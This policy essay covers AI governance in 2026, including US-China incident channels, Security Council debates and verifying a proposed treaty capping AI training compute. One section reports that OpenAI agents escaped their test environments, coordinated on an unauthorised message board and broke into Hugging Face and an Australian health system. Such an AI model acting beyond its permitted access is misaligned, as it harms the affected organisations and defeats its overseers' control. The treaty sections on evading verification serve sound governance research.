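Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The United States is not a member. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the ceremony.

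*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the new body as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Chinese officials have called it a "useful supplement" to the UN and a platform for countries to work together on innovation. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* also favours the organisation but gives it a larger role, contrasting a China-led path for governing AI through the organisation with a US-led path through export controls.

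China has not presented the organisation as a place to settle disputes, and the organisation has no known procedure for hearing them. Many founding treaties include a clause on disagreements about the treaty's own meaning, usually requiring negotiation or arbitration, but such a clause would not help with a dispute over chips or an AI accident. China has also already founded a separate mediation body, the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, under a convention that 33 countries signed in May 2025. It can mediate between states that agree to use it, so governments wanting Chinese-backed mediation over AI would more naturally go there.

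The Shanghai organisation could still be useful to its members. If Indonesia and China disagreed about a Chinese company's data centre in Indonesia, officials who met regularly in Shanghai might settle it quietly. But Abbott and Snidal argue that an organisation needs some independence from each member, and this is especially important for one that China hosts. Governments will want evidence that the staff can displease China before they trust them with a complaint against it. The organisation cannot ease the main dispute over chips while the United States stays out.

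### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. It adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, Britain, Israel, Japan, Canada and the EU have all signed. The convention needs five ratifications to come into force, at least three from Council members, and did not have them by the end of 2025. The United States signed under President Biden, and President Trump's hostility to global rules on AI makes American ratification unlikely. China has not signed, and the Council expelled Russia in 2022.

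Parties to the convention must make sure that their public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other private companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". This choice was a compromise between the United States, which had wanted the convention to cover only governments, and the EU, which wanted it to cover companies too. One party can therefore impose legal duties on its AI companies while another relies largely on voluntary commitments, and both comply with the convention. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

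Parties that disagree about what the convention requires must seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, and the conference of the parties can help them. The convention does not require them to go to court or arbitration. It is harder law than a UN resolution because it binds those who join, but its obligations are loose and no third party can enforce them. A government would also struggle to show that a neighbour had broken the treaty by regulating a company too lightly.

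### How much choice governments have

The United States launched its own group for AI supply chains, Pax Silica, in December 2025. By the end of the group's June 2026 summit, 24 partners had signed its non-binding declaration.

| Body or agreement | United States | China | Help with disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Objects, but attends the Dialogue | Supports | Evidence and discussion only |
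| World AI Cooperation Organization | Outside | Founder and host | No known procedure |
| Pax Silica | Leader | Outside | No known procedure |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed in 2024 | Outside | Negotiation, with help from the parties' conference |

These bodies give governments many chances for forum shopping but little reason for it yet. A state gains by choosing a friendly body when that body can issue a ruling or set a standard that others respect. So far the choice mostly affects who attends which meeting. Countries can also join both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and helped found the Shanghai organisation in July, according to CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Belonging to both lets a smaller country seek chips and investment from each rival, and gives it a reason to oppose rules that would force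 it to choose.

Having several forums can also help a government avoid all of them. At the meeting that approved the Russian draft, the United States opposed the separate text on trade, arguing that the subject belonged in other forums, including the World Trade Organization. But the United States rejects any WTO review of its chip controls.

There is no sign that any of the new bodies has changed an export control. The American rule on foreign data centres appeared in the same month as the Second Committee's vote, four months after the Geneva meeting. China's threatened countermeasures did not depend on the UN or the Shanghai organisation. Both governments would very probably have acted the same way without these bodies.

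Forum shopping could become a serious problem once the bodies begin to set technical standards. China's main state institute for information technology launched an initiative on evaluating AI models at a UN summit in July and invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests. If the Shanghai organisation's members adopted one set of safety tests and Pax Silica's partners another, the two sides would have no common standard for judging an accident. A government whose company had released a dangerous model could point to the tests its own side had approved.

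## The AI agent incidents of 2026, the Security Council and the US-China channel

In June and July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI entered computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as web browsers and computer code. By the end of September, the UN Security Council had discussed the danger, and the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to set up an incident channel, a line of contact for governments to tell each other about dangerous events.

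### Who learned of the break-ins

In the July incident, a group of OpenAI's agents left the environments in which the company was testing them, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for developers to share. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel described the incident in September. Governments therefore waited about two months for an account from an international body.

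The June incident affected the Australian government. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI said that during internal training and evaluation one of its models had entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia learned of the breach only months later, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The prime minister disclosed it in New York on 23 September, the day the Security Council met. Australia does not appear to have complained to an international body or taken any step against the United States.

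Neither incident set two rival states against each other. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, so American courts and police could deal with the July break-in. Australia is a close US ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had instead entered a Chinese health database in June, and Chinese engineers had found the intrusion before OpenAI told anyone, Beijing would have had to decide whether an American company had made a mistake or American intelligence was behind it. The US government might not have known either, because OpenAI held the evidence.

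### The Security Council meetings

The Council first met formally on AI in July 2023 (United Nations, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*). South Korea chaired another debate in September 2025 (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). That December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security (Stimson Center, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*). None of this seems to have led to a resolution.

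France held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a ministerial briefing for the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. Because the Council deals with international peace and security, France justified the meeting by arguing that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get. Liberia's ambassador agreed that technology affecting war and sovereignty was the Council's business.

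Three company heads and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, all asked for some form of incident reporting. The table is based on the summary in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

| Speaker | What to report | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | AI incidents, under a common definition | A shared reporting mechanism |
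| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Incidents, classified accurately and quickly, and new vulnerabilities | Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Incidents significant to global security | Not specified |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Full traces, meaning complete records of what an agent did | The global community |

These proposals would have treated the Australian breach differently. It probably wasn't significant to global security, so Amodei's system might not have covered it. Under Altman's, the Australian government would have learned of it, but the public might not have. Under Delangue's, everyone would have, including people who might copy the agent's methods. Each speaker also had an interest in the outcome. Delangue argued for openness, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to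 do much of the reporting.

The United States rejected new international controls. Its representative, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and technology blocs that force countries to take sides, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China also wanted companies to submit to public oversight.

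The Council does not appear to have decided anything. Briefings let outsiders inform members and seldom end with a vote. The United States could also have vetoed any resolution requiring countries to report incidents. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, suggested a different forum. He said Britain would seek a single set of safety standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, so the American objection would be an obstacle there too.

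On 24 November the Council held an open debate, in which countries outside the Council can also speak, on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods of evaluating its risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He again called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, three days after the Geneva conference had declined to start them. The debate covered safety, disinformation and the use of AI in war, and there is no sign that it made a duty to report incidents more likely.

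### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The US government opposed global rules, but on 20 September, three days before the briefing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had suggested an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of it. So the US government objected more to the forum and to binding rules than to warning a rival.

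The US and Chinese governments held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but did not follow it up. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to restart the talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). China's commerce ministry said that the first new dialogue took place in September as part of the trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Donald Trump agreed to establish a regular dialogue and an incident channel, but the two governments described the agreement differently.

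| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| What the channel covers | Serious incidents involving either country's SI models | AI-related incidents |
| Other topics named | Testing models before release; human authority over important decisions | Risks and benefits in general |

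The American column combines the White House's announcement, as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), with Bessent's speech of 10 November. The Chinese column follows Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the foreign ministry's statement.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders chose the term "super intelligence" (SI) together. China's announcement, however, used the ordinary term, AI. The difference could affect which incidents the channel covers. If it covers only SI models, an American official could decide that a modest model found moving through a health database does not count. "AI-related incidents" might include that case, but also a crashed autonomous drone or a faked video of a politician. The American wording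 also refers to models that one of the two countries knows to be its own, which leaves unclear what happens when one of them finds an agent that neither recognises.

Neither government has said who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or how the recipient should respond. The two governments did agree to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

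The most specific agenda for November came from a Chinese state-media account, 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Officials would first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what to do about a government that failed to report. Finally, they would place AI in a wider framework that gave more countries a voice. The account also said that time had been very short in September, which would explain why the announcement contained so little.

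### Whether the November exchange took place

Neither government seems to have announced that the AI exchange scheduled for November took place. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that its purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. Chinese news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the channel nor a round of the dialogue. Trump said that day that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On 24 November,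 a photo caption above an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the exchange as scheduled for that month.

Officials may have met without saying so, or Washington may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. There is also no public sign that anyone has opened the channel, tested it or sent an alert through it. The two governments have been slow with other new arrangements too. The Board of Trade they set up after the May summit first met on 13 November, by video, according to Ng. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

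### What an alert can tell a suspicious government

Suppose a government finds a foreign AI agent in the computers that run its power grid and thinks an attack and an accident equally likely. It can compare how an innocent rival and a hostile one would each behave. To use invented numbers, suppose a rival that had lost control of an agent would send a warning before the victim noticed in 60% of cases, while an attacker would send one as a trick in only 5%.

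| What the victim sees | Chance that it is an attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the rival yet | 50% |
| A warning before it found the agent | 8% |
| No warning, although it expected one | 70% |
| A denial when it asks, if all innocent rivals and 95% of attackers would deny | 49% |

An early warning is evidence against an attack because attackers rarely want to alert their victims, and it is stronger evidence if it includes a way to stop the agent. A denial in reply to an accusation is almost no evidence, as Fearon's argument about announcements would predict, because a guilty government can issue one as easily as an innocent government can. The third row shows a drawback of having a channel, because governments that expect warnings treat silence as a sign of guilt. The last row covers only the denial, not the missing warning. A government that had expected a warning, found the agent itself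 and then heard a denial would still think an attack about 69% likely.

These figures assume that the rival government knows about its own accident. If companies tell their governments so late that an innocent rival could give an early warning only 10% of the time, the channel loses most of its value. A warning would then lower the chance that the incident was an attack only to 33%, because false warnings would be half as common as honest ones. Silence would leave that chance at about 51%. Australia's experience suggests that such delays are realistic. In the week of the September summit, Fortune was still reporting new details about rogue OpenAI agents, including a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users.

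Like formal consultations, a channel can also give governments more time, and technicians can isolate the agent while the sender waits for a reply. But a message contains only what the sender chooses to disclose. It gives the recipient no right to examine a company's records, and it cannot establish who was at fault. A government may also withhold an alert that would reveal how capable its models are. Former American officials recommended the talks to Washington partly for insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow, which gives Beijing a reason to say little. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

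### The Moscow hotline and the rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to deliver, so Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had his final reply read out on the radio. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum that specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end. The hotline, a set of teleprinters with no telephone, opened ten weeks later. By early December 2026, about ten weeks had also passed since Trump and Xi agreed on the AI channel.

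In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and told Moscow over the hotline that they were going only to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack. Two days later the Soviet premier used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer. The hotline helped the two governments understand each other in both cases, even though the second message was a threat.

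Leaders could still lie over the hotline between Washington and Moscow. When President Jimmy Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. Soviet troops had just killed the Afghan president, and Carter said publicly that Brezhnev's answer was false.

The hotline memorandum did not list the events a government had to report. For nuclear accidents, an agreement of September 1971 required each side to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side also had to give notice if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, so the duty did not depend on knowing whose they were. The AI channel has no public equivalent of either rule. Christopher LaRoche, writing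 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for giving notice and no agreed idea of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 went further and changed how the two navies behaved. Their ships had been shadowing and sometimes hitting each other, and an American destroyer had collided with Soviet ships twice in two days in 1967. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships, and to signal their intentions. Naval officers passed complaints through attachés and met every year to review them. Serious incidents became much rarer, even in October 1973, when about 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean during another Arab-Israeli war.

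Relations were already improving in 1972, so not all the credit belongs to the agreement. But the reviews continued after the invasion of Afghanistan, when much other cooperation stopped, which suggests that the navies found them useful. The reviews could not settle a legal dispute, though. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed and the United States believed it had a right to cross.

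An AI version would be harder to keep, because a captain could see a gun turn towards his ship and both navies knew whose ships were whose. Nobody can yet tell as easily where an agent came from or whether its developer lost control of it. Still, two governments could agree that companies must not test agents with access to the internet unless someone can shut them down. That would prevent some accidents, whereas a hotline can only help after one has happened.

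A more recent precedent involves computer attacks. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use a link originally built for nuclear notifications to ask about suspicious cyber activity. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about hacking related to the American election. Russia continued to deny responsibility. It did not disrupt the voting itself, but it may never have planned to, so it's hard to say whether the warning had any effect.

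### The calls that China did not answer

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The fighter pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American officials could not reach their Chinese contacts by phone for hours, although a hotline had linked the two presidents since 1998. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the American ambassador delivered a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing. Each government continued to blame the other for the collision.

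China refused a call again in February 2023. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked to speak to his counterpart on the day an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. China's defence ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. China had described the balloon as a civilian airship blown off course by the wind. The United States was confident that it was for surveillance, but American officials later told reporters that the wind might have changed its route, and the Pentagon said that the balloon had collected nothing over the country. China's claim of an accident may therefore have been partly true, but the United States had no quick way to check it.

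In both cases the equipment worked, but officials in Beijing did not want to talk, or were not allowed to until their leaders had agreed on a position. Some Chinese strategists also distrust crisis lines in principle, because they think a safety net encourages American forces to operate closer to China. This helps explain why *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls in its title for "a habit of talking" before an emergency.

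A written alert should be less affected by such reluctance than a telephone call, because it needs only a duty officer to read it and pass it on, not a minister at the other end. The known agent incidents of 2026 also came from an American company, so Washington would have sent the warning and Beijing would only have had to receive it. A question in the other direction might still go unanswered. Holding the first AI talks within the trade consultations also created a risk. In August 2022 China cancelled several kinds of military contact after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. If it treats AI alerts the same way, the next serious dispute over chips or tariffs could close the channel when both sides most need it.

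### Whether two countries are enough

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and their rules at sea without a UN body to run them. China and the United States could do the same for AI to reduce the risk of going to war with each other by mistake. The two could agree on a definition of an incident in weeks, whereas nearly 200 governments might take years. A bilateral channel would also let Washington cooperate without accepting the global governance that Kratsios rejected.

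The US-China channel would not have helped Australia when an American company's model entered an Australian system, because the channel only carries messages between Washington and Beijing. Smaller countries might get similar promises from each power, but they have less to offer in return and would depend on that power's goodwill.

The Chernobyl disaster led governments to adopt a universal rule for reporting nuclear accidents. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others, directly or through the IAEA, if an accident may spread radiation across borders. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. Governments agreed quickly partly because secrecy had already failed, whereas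 an AI agent may leave no trace that a neighbouring country can detect.

The World Health Organization has a further power that an AI body might copy. Under rules adopted in 2005, it can collect unofficial reports of an outbreak and ask the government concerned to confirm them. The government should give an initial answer within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked China about reports of pneumonia in Wuhan, and Chinese officials provided information on 3 January. The WHO could not force China to answer on time, but as a universal body it could ask on behalf of countries that Beijing might have ignored. An AI body could likewise ask a government to confirm an attack that a company such as Hugging Face had reported before any government did.

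The two approaches could support each other. If Washington and Beijing agreed on what counts as a serious incident, other governments would have a strong reason to adopt their definition, because most frontier models come from those two countries. A definition from a UN process could help the two avoid arguing over whose term to use. China says it wants the discussion to widen in this way. The United States has so far treated the bilateral channel as an alternative to global rules, which leaves other countries to learn of an escaped agent from the company that built it, from the press, or by finding it in their own systems.

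## A proposed treaty limiting AI training, and whether breaches could be detected

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would carry only what each government chose to send, but neither would keep to a treaty limiting AI training without some way of checking that the other was not secretly training a forbidden model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction, and they want to postpone it, possibly for decades. They accept that no government is ready to sign, but the draft has fifteen articles and is specific enough about limits, inspectors and deadlines for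 others to test it.

### What the draft would forbid

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Operations in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run before it starts |
| Over 10^24 | Banned |
| Over 10^23, for further training of a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

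These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they count operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the same proxy, on the grounds that researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to base a treaty on it.

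People could keep using existing models. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared to the treaty's technical body. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. The draft would also ban research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips.

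### Who would judge a suspected breach

The Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections and adjust the thresholds. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

A government that suspects a breach would notify the accused government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser was not satisfied with the explanation, it could ask the Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agreed, the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could therefore arrive in about a week, compared with up to 24 days under the Iran deal.

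But the consensus rule means that the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it. No member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years, so even a stronger right to inspect might go unused. The draft partly makes up for the veto by giving both powers everything the technical body learns, so that each can reach its own conclusion. Refusing to open a site would also look suspicious.

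A party with "credible evidence" of a serious breach could then take what the draft calls Protective Actions. As a last resort, these include cyber operations and military strikes against AI hardware. The party would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the others would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the action afterwards, but if the United States or China had carried it out, that country could veto any criticism. The treaty would therefore authorize in advance some of the steps states now take alone. Its short deadlines are meant to persuade governments to wait for a ruling first, but whether they would wait depends largely on how good the evidence is.

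### How big a forbidden run is

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. A chip in a large cluster might achieve 40% of its top speed, because it spends time waiting for data from other chips. That gives 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold for a "frontier" model under California law, therefore needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days.

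Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, is about 2.25 times as fast at the same numerical precision.

| Size of run | H100s needed for 100 days | B200s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 13,000 |
| 10^24 (the draft's ban) | 290 | 130 |
| 10^22 (the approval threshold) | 3 | 1 or 2 |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding clusters below 100 may be quite difficult. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would be conspicuous, but a run just over the treaty's limit would need only a cluster of a size they are unsure agencies could find. Governments therefore could not enforce the limit by watching from outside, so the draft tries to account for every cluster above 16 chips. On Scher and colleagues' own, faster assumptions, 16 H100s would take two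 years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The complaint procedure would suit a hidden cluster of a few hundred chips, which would need months to reach the limit, but it is too slow for large declared sites. At the rate above, 29,000 H100s do about 10^24 operations a day, so they could pass the limit before the accused government had to acknowledge a complaint. For these sites the draft relies on inspectors and instruments permanently on site. Passing the limit would not be a disaster in itself, since many ordinary models have done so, and reaching 10^26 would take the site 100 days.

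### How the limit weakens over time

A developer could spread the 10^26 run over several sites. Ten sites would need 2,900 H100s each, and a hundred would need 290 each. Satellite images would then be much less useful, but the total number of chips would be the same, so a good register could still show that some were missing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers will be able to spread training like this with little loss of efficiency, though it calls this assumption pessimistic. If so, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

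Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, and would fit under the 10^24 limit in a little over four. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold, which would take nearly two years at the usual rate.

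If the treaty body divided its 16-chip limit by three each year, the limit would fall below a single H100 within three years, and inspectors would have to start monitoring ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues regard that as both impractical and wrong, so their proposed treaty would ban the research rather than keep lowering the limits.

The ban on research would be harder to check than the limit on training, because developing an idea doesn't require a dedicated building and a small team might produce an important one. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and monitoring where researchers work. It estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Governments could also use these methods to track scientists for other reasons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that others could misuse the tools.

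The draft's focus on training is also out of date. Its authors chose it because, in August 2025, they did not think running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. By late 2026, AI models were doing a growing share of the leading companies' research. A treaty signed now would probably have to provide for monitoring how developers use their models as well as how they train them. The authors expect monitoring use to be harder, and perhaps impossible.

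### Which checks exist today

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND study *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that a developer did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that its declared data centres did nothing else, and that it has no undeclared ones. Anyone trying to cheat would target the weakest check, so excellent checks on three parts cannot make up for a poor check on the fourth.

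| Check | What it can show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who has how many chips, and where | No international register |
| Satellite and power data | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Long practised for nuclear plants, but no treaty allows it for AI |
| On-chip records | Which program ran, and on what data | Commercial versions exist, but a major state might defeat them |
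| Re-running samples | Whether declared training happened as described | Research stage |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of breach | Could start soon, but reliability is unknown |

Tracking new chips looks feasible because TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes a machine needed to produce them. The millions of chips already sold are harder to account for. Satellite images and electricity use help to find large sites, but show little about what the chips inside are doing. An inspector on site can count the chips and check seals, but cannot see what the chips are computing either.

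Several manufacturers already sell chips with "confidential computing", which can keep data secret from the machine's owner and sign a record of which program ran. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested this technology with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. Each side kept its data private, and both could inspect the code that ran on it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, says this approach could work at scale today for commercial models, but warns that manufacturers did not design it to withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China. Owners might have to replace chips that turned out to be insecure, and Baker and colleagues estimate that this would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly found in April that on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of compliant training do not yet exist in a form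 good enough for a treaty.

Separate devices might avoid this problem because inspectors could examine them and fit them to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a cluster and the outside world. Someone would still have to interpret the recording, and the method is not designed to find undeclared chips.

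Inspectors can check a developer's declared training by re-running samples of it. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors choose a stretch of the training at random, repeat it from one snapshot and check whether the result matches the next. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, 60 random tests would have a 95% chance of covering at least one of them. But different chips round numbers differently, so an honest result may match only approximately. The test also can't detect work that the developer left out of its declaration. To find such work, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the power the chips use with what the declared work should need, which would reveal large discrepancies but not small ones.

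Whistleblowers could expose a breach with little new technology. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If 300 people knew of a breach and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. With 30 people, the chance would be 26%. Governments might choose those 30 for their loyalty, and as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will need to know. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, and the draft treaty would also promise whistleblowers asylum.

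Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification for AI weapons. The serious effort needed has probably not begun. Baker and colleagues mention research grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of devices, and expected another $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms in general. Together, these sums roughly equal one year's cost of the IAEA's checks under the Iran deal, for which the IAEA already had methods of measuring uranium.

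### What an alarm would mean

Even good checks produce false alarms. Suppose that 5% of the parties under inspection cheat, and compare two sets of checks.

| Per 1,000 parties, 50 of them cheating | Weaker checks | Better checks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cheats caught | 70% | 95% |
| Share of honest parties flagged | 10% | 1% |
| Correct alarms | 35 | 47.5 |
| False alarms | 95 | 9.5 |
| Chance that an alarm means cheating | 27% | 83% |
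| Chance that a party with no alarm is cheating | 1.7% | 0.3% |

With the weaker checks, almost three alarms in four are false, because honest parties far outnumber cheats. Most of the improvement in the second column comes from flagging fewer honest parties. If the checks caught 95% of cheats but flagged 10% of honest parties, only 33% of alarms would be correct. If they caught only 70% of cheats but flagged just 1% of honest parties, 79% would be. Research on AI verification tends to focus on whether a cheat could escape detection, but a treaty between suspicious rivals may depend more on how often honest parties set off the alarm.

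A government's existing suspicion also affects how it interprets an alarm. If it thought its rival 30% likely to be cheating, an alarm from the weaker checks would raise that to 75%. A state like the one in the earlier inspectorate example, which acts when it thinks a breach is more than 25% likely, would act even on the alarm that put the likelihood at 27%.

If one check of the weaker kind raised an alarm, the chance of cheating would be 27%. If a second, independent check of that kind also raised one, the chance would rise to 72%. Baker and colleagues describe their methods as largely independent, which is a good reason to use several. The second alarm would add much less if both had the same innocent cause, such as a faulty declaration.

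False alarms would also use up the inspectors' time. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If a country had 500 compliant clusters and the checks wrongly flagged 10% of them in a year, there would be 50 false alarms, more than the inspectors could follow up. At 1%, there would be five.

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an unclear result in stages. The inspecting side would ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, then ask for more intrusive tests. In an extreme case, it could demand that the developer switch its chips off during the investigation. A pause is expensive and would not stop training in an undiscovered cluster, but it would stop a suspected run in a declared data centre without force, and the developer could start again if it had not broken the treaty.

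### What inspectors would learn besides

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the need for monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. A government wants to see enough to be sure its rival complies, but the rival does not want to reveal so much that it becomes easier to attack. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they cannot agree, even though both would be better off with a deal. Iraq had this worry about UN inspectors in the 1990s, with some reason. American intelligence reportedly used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

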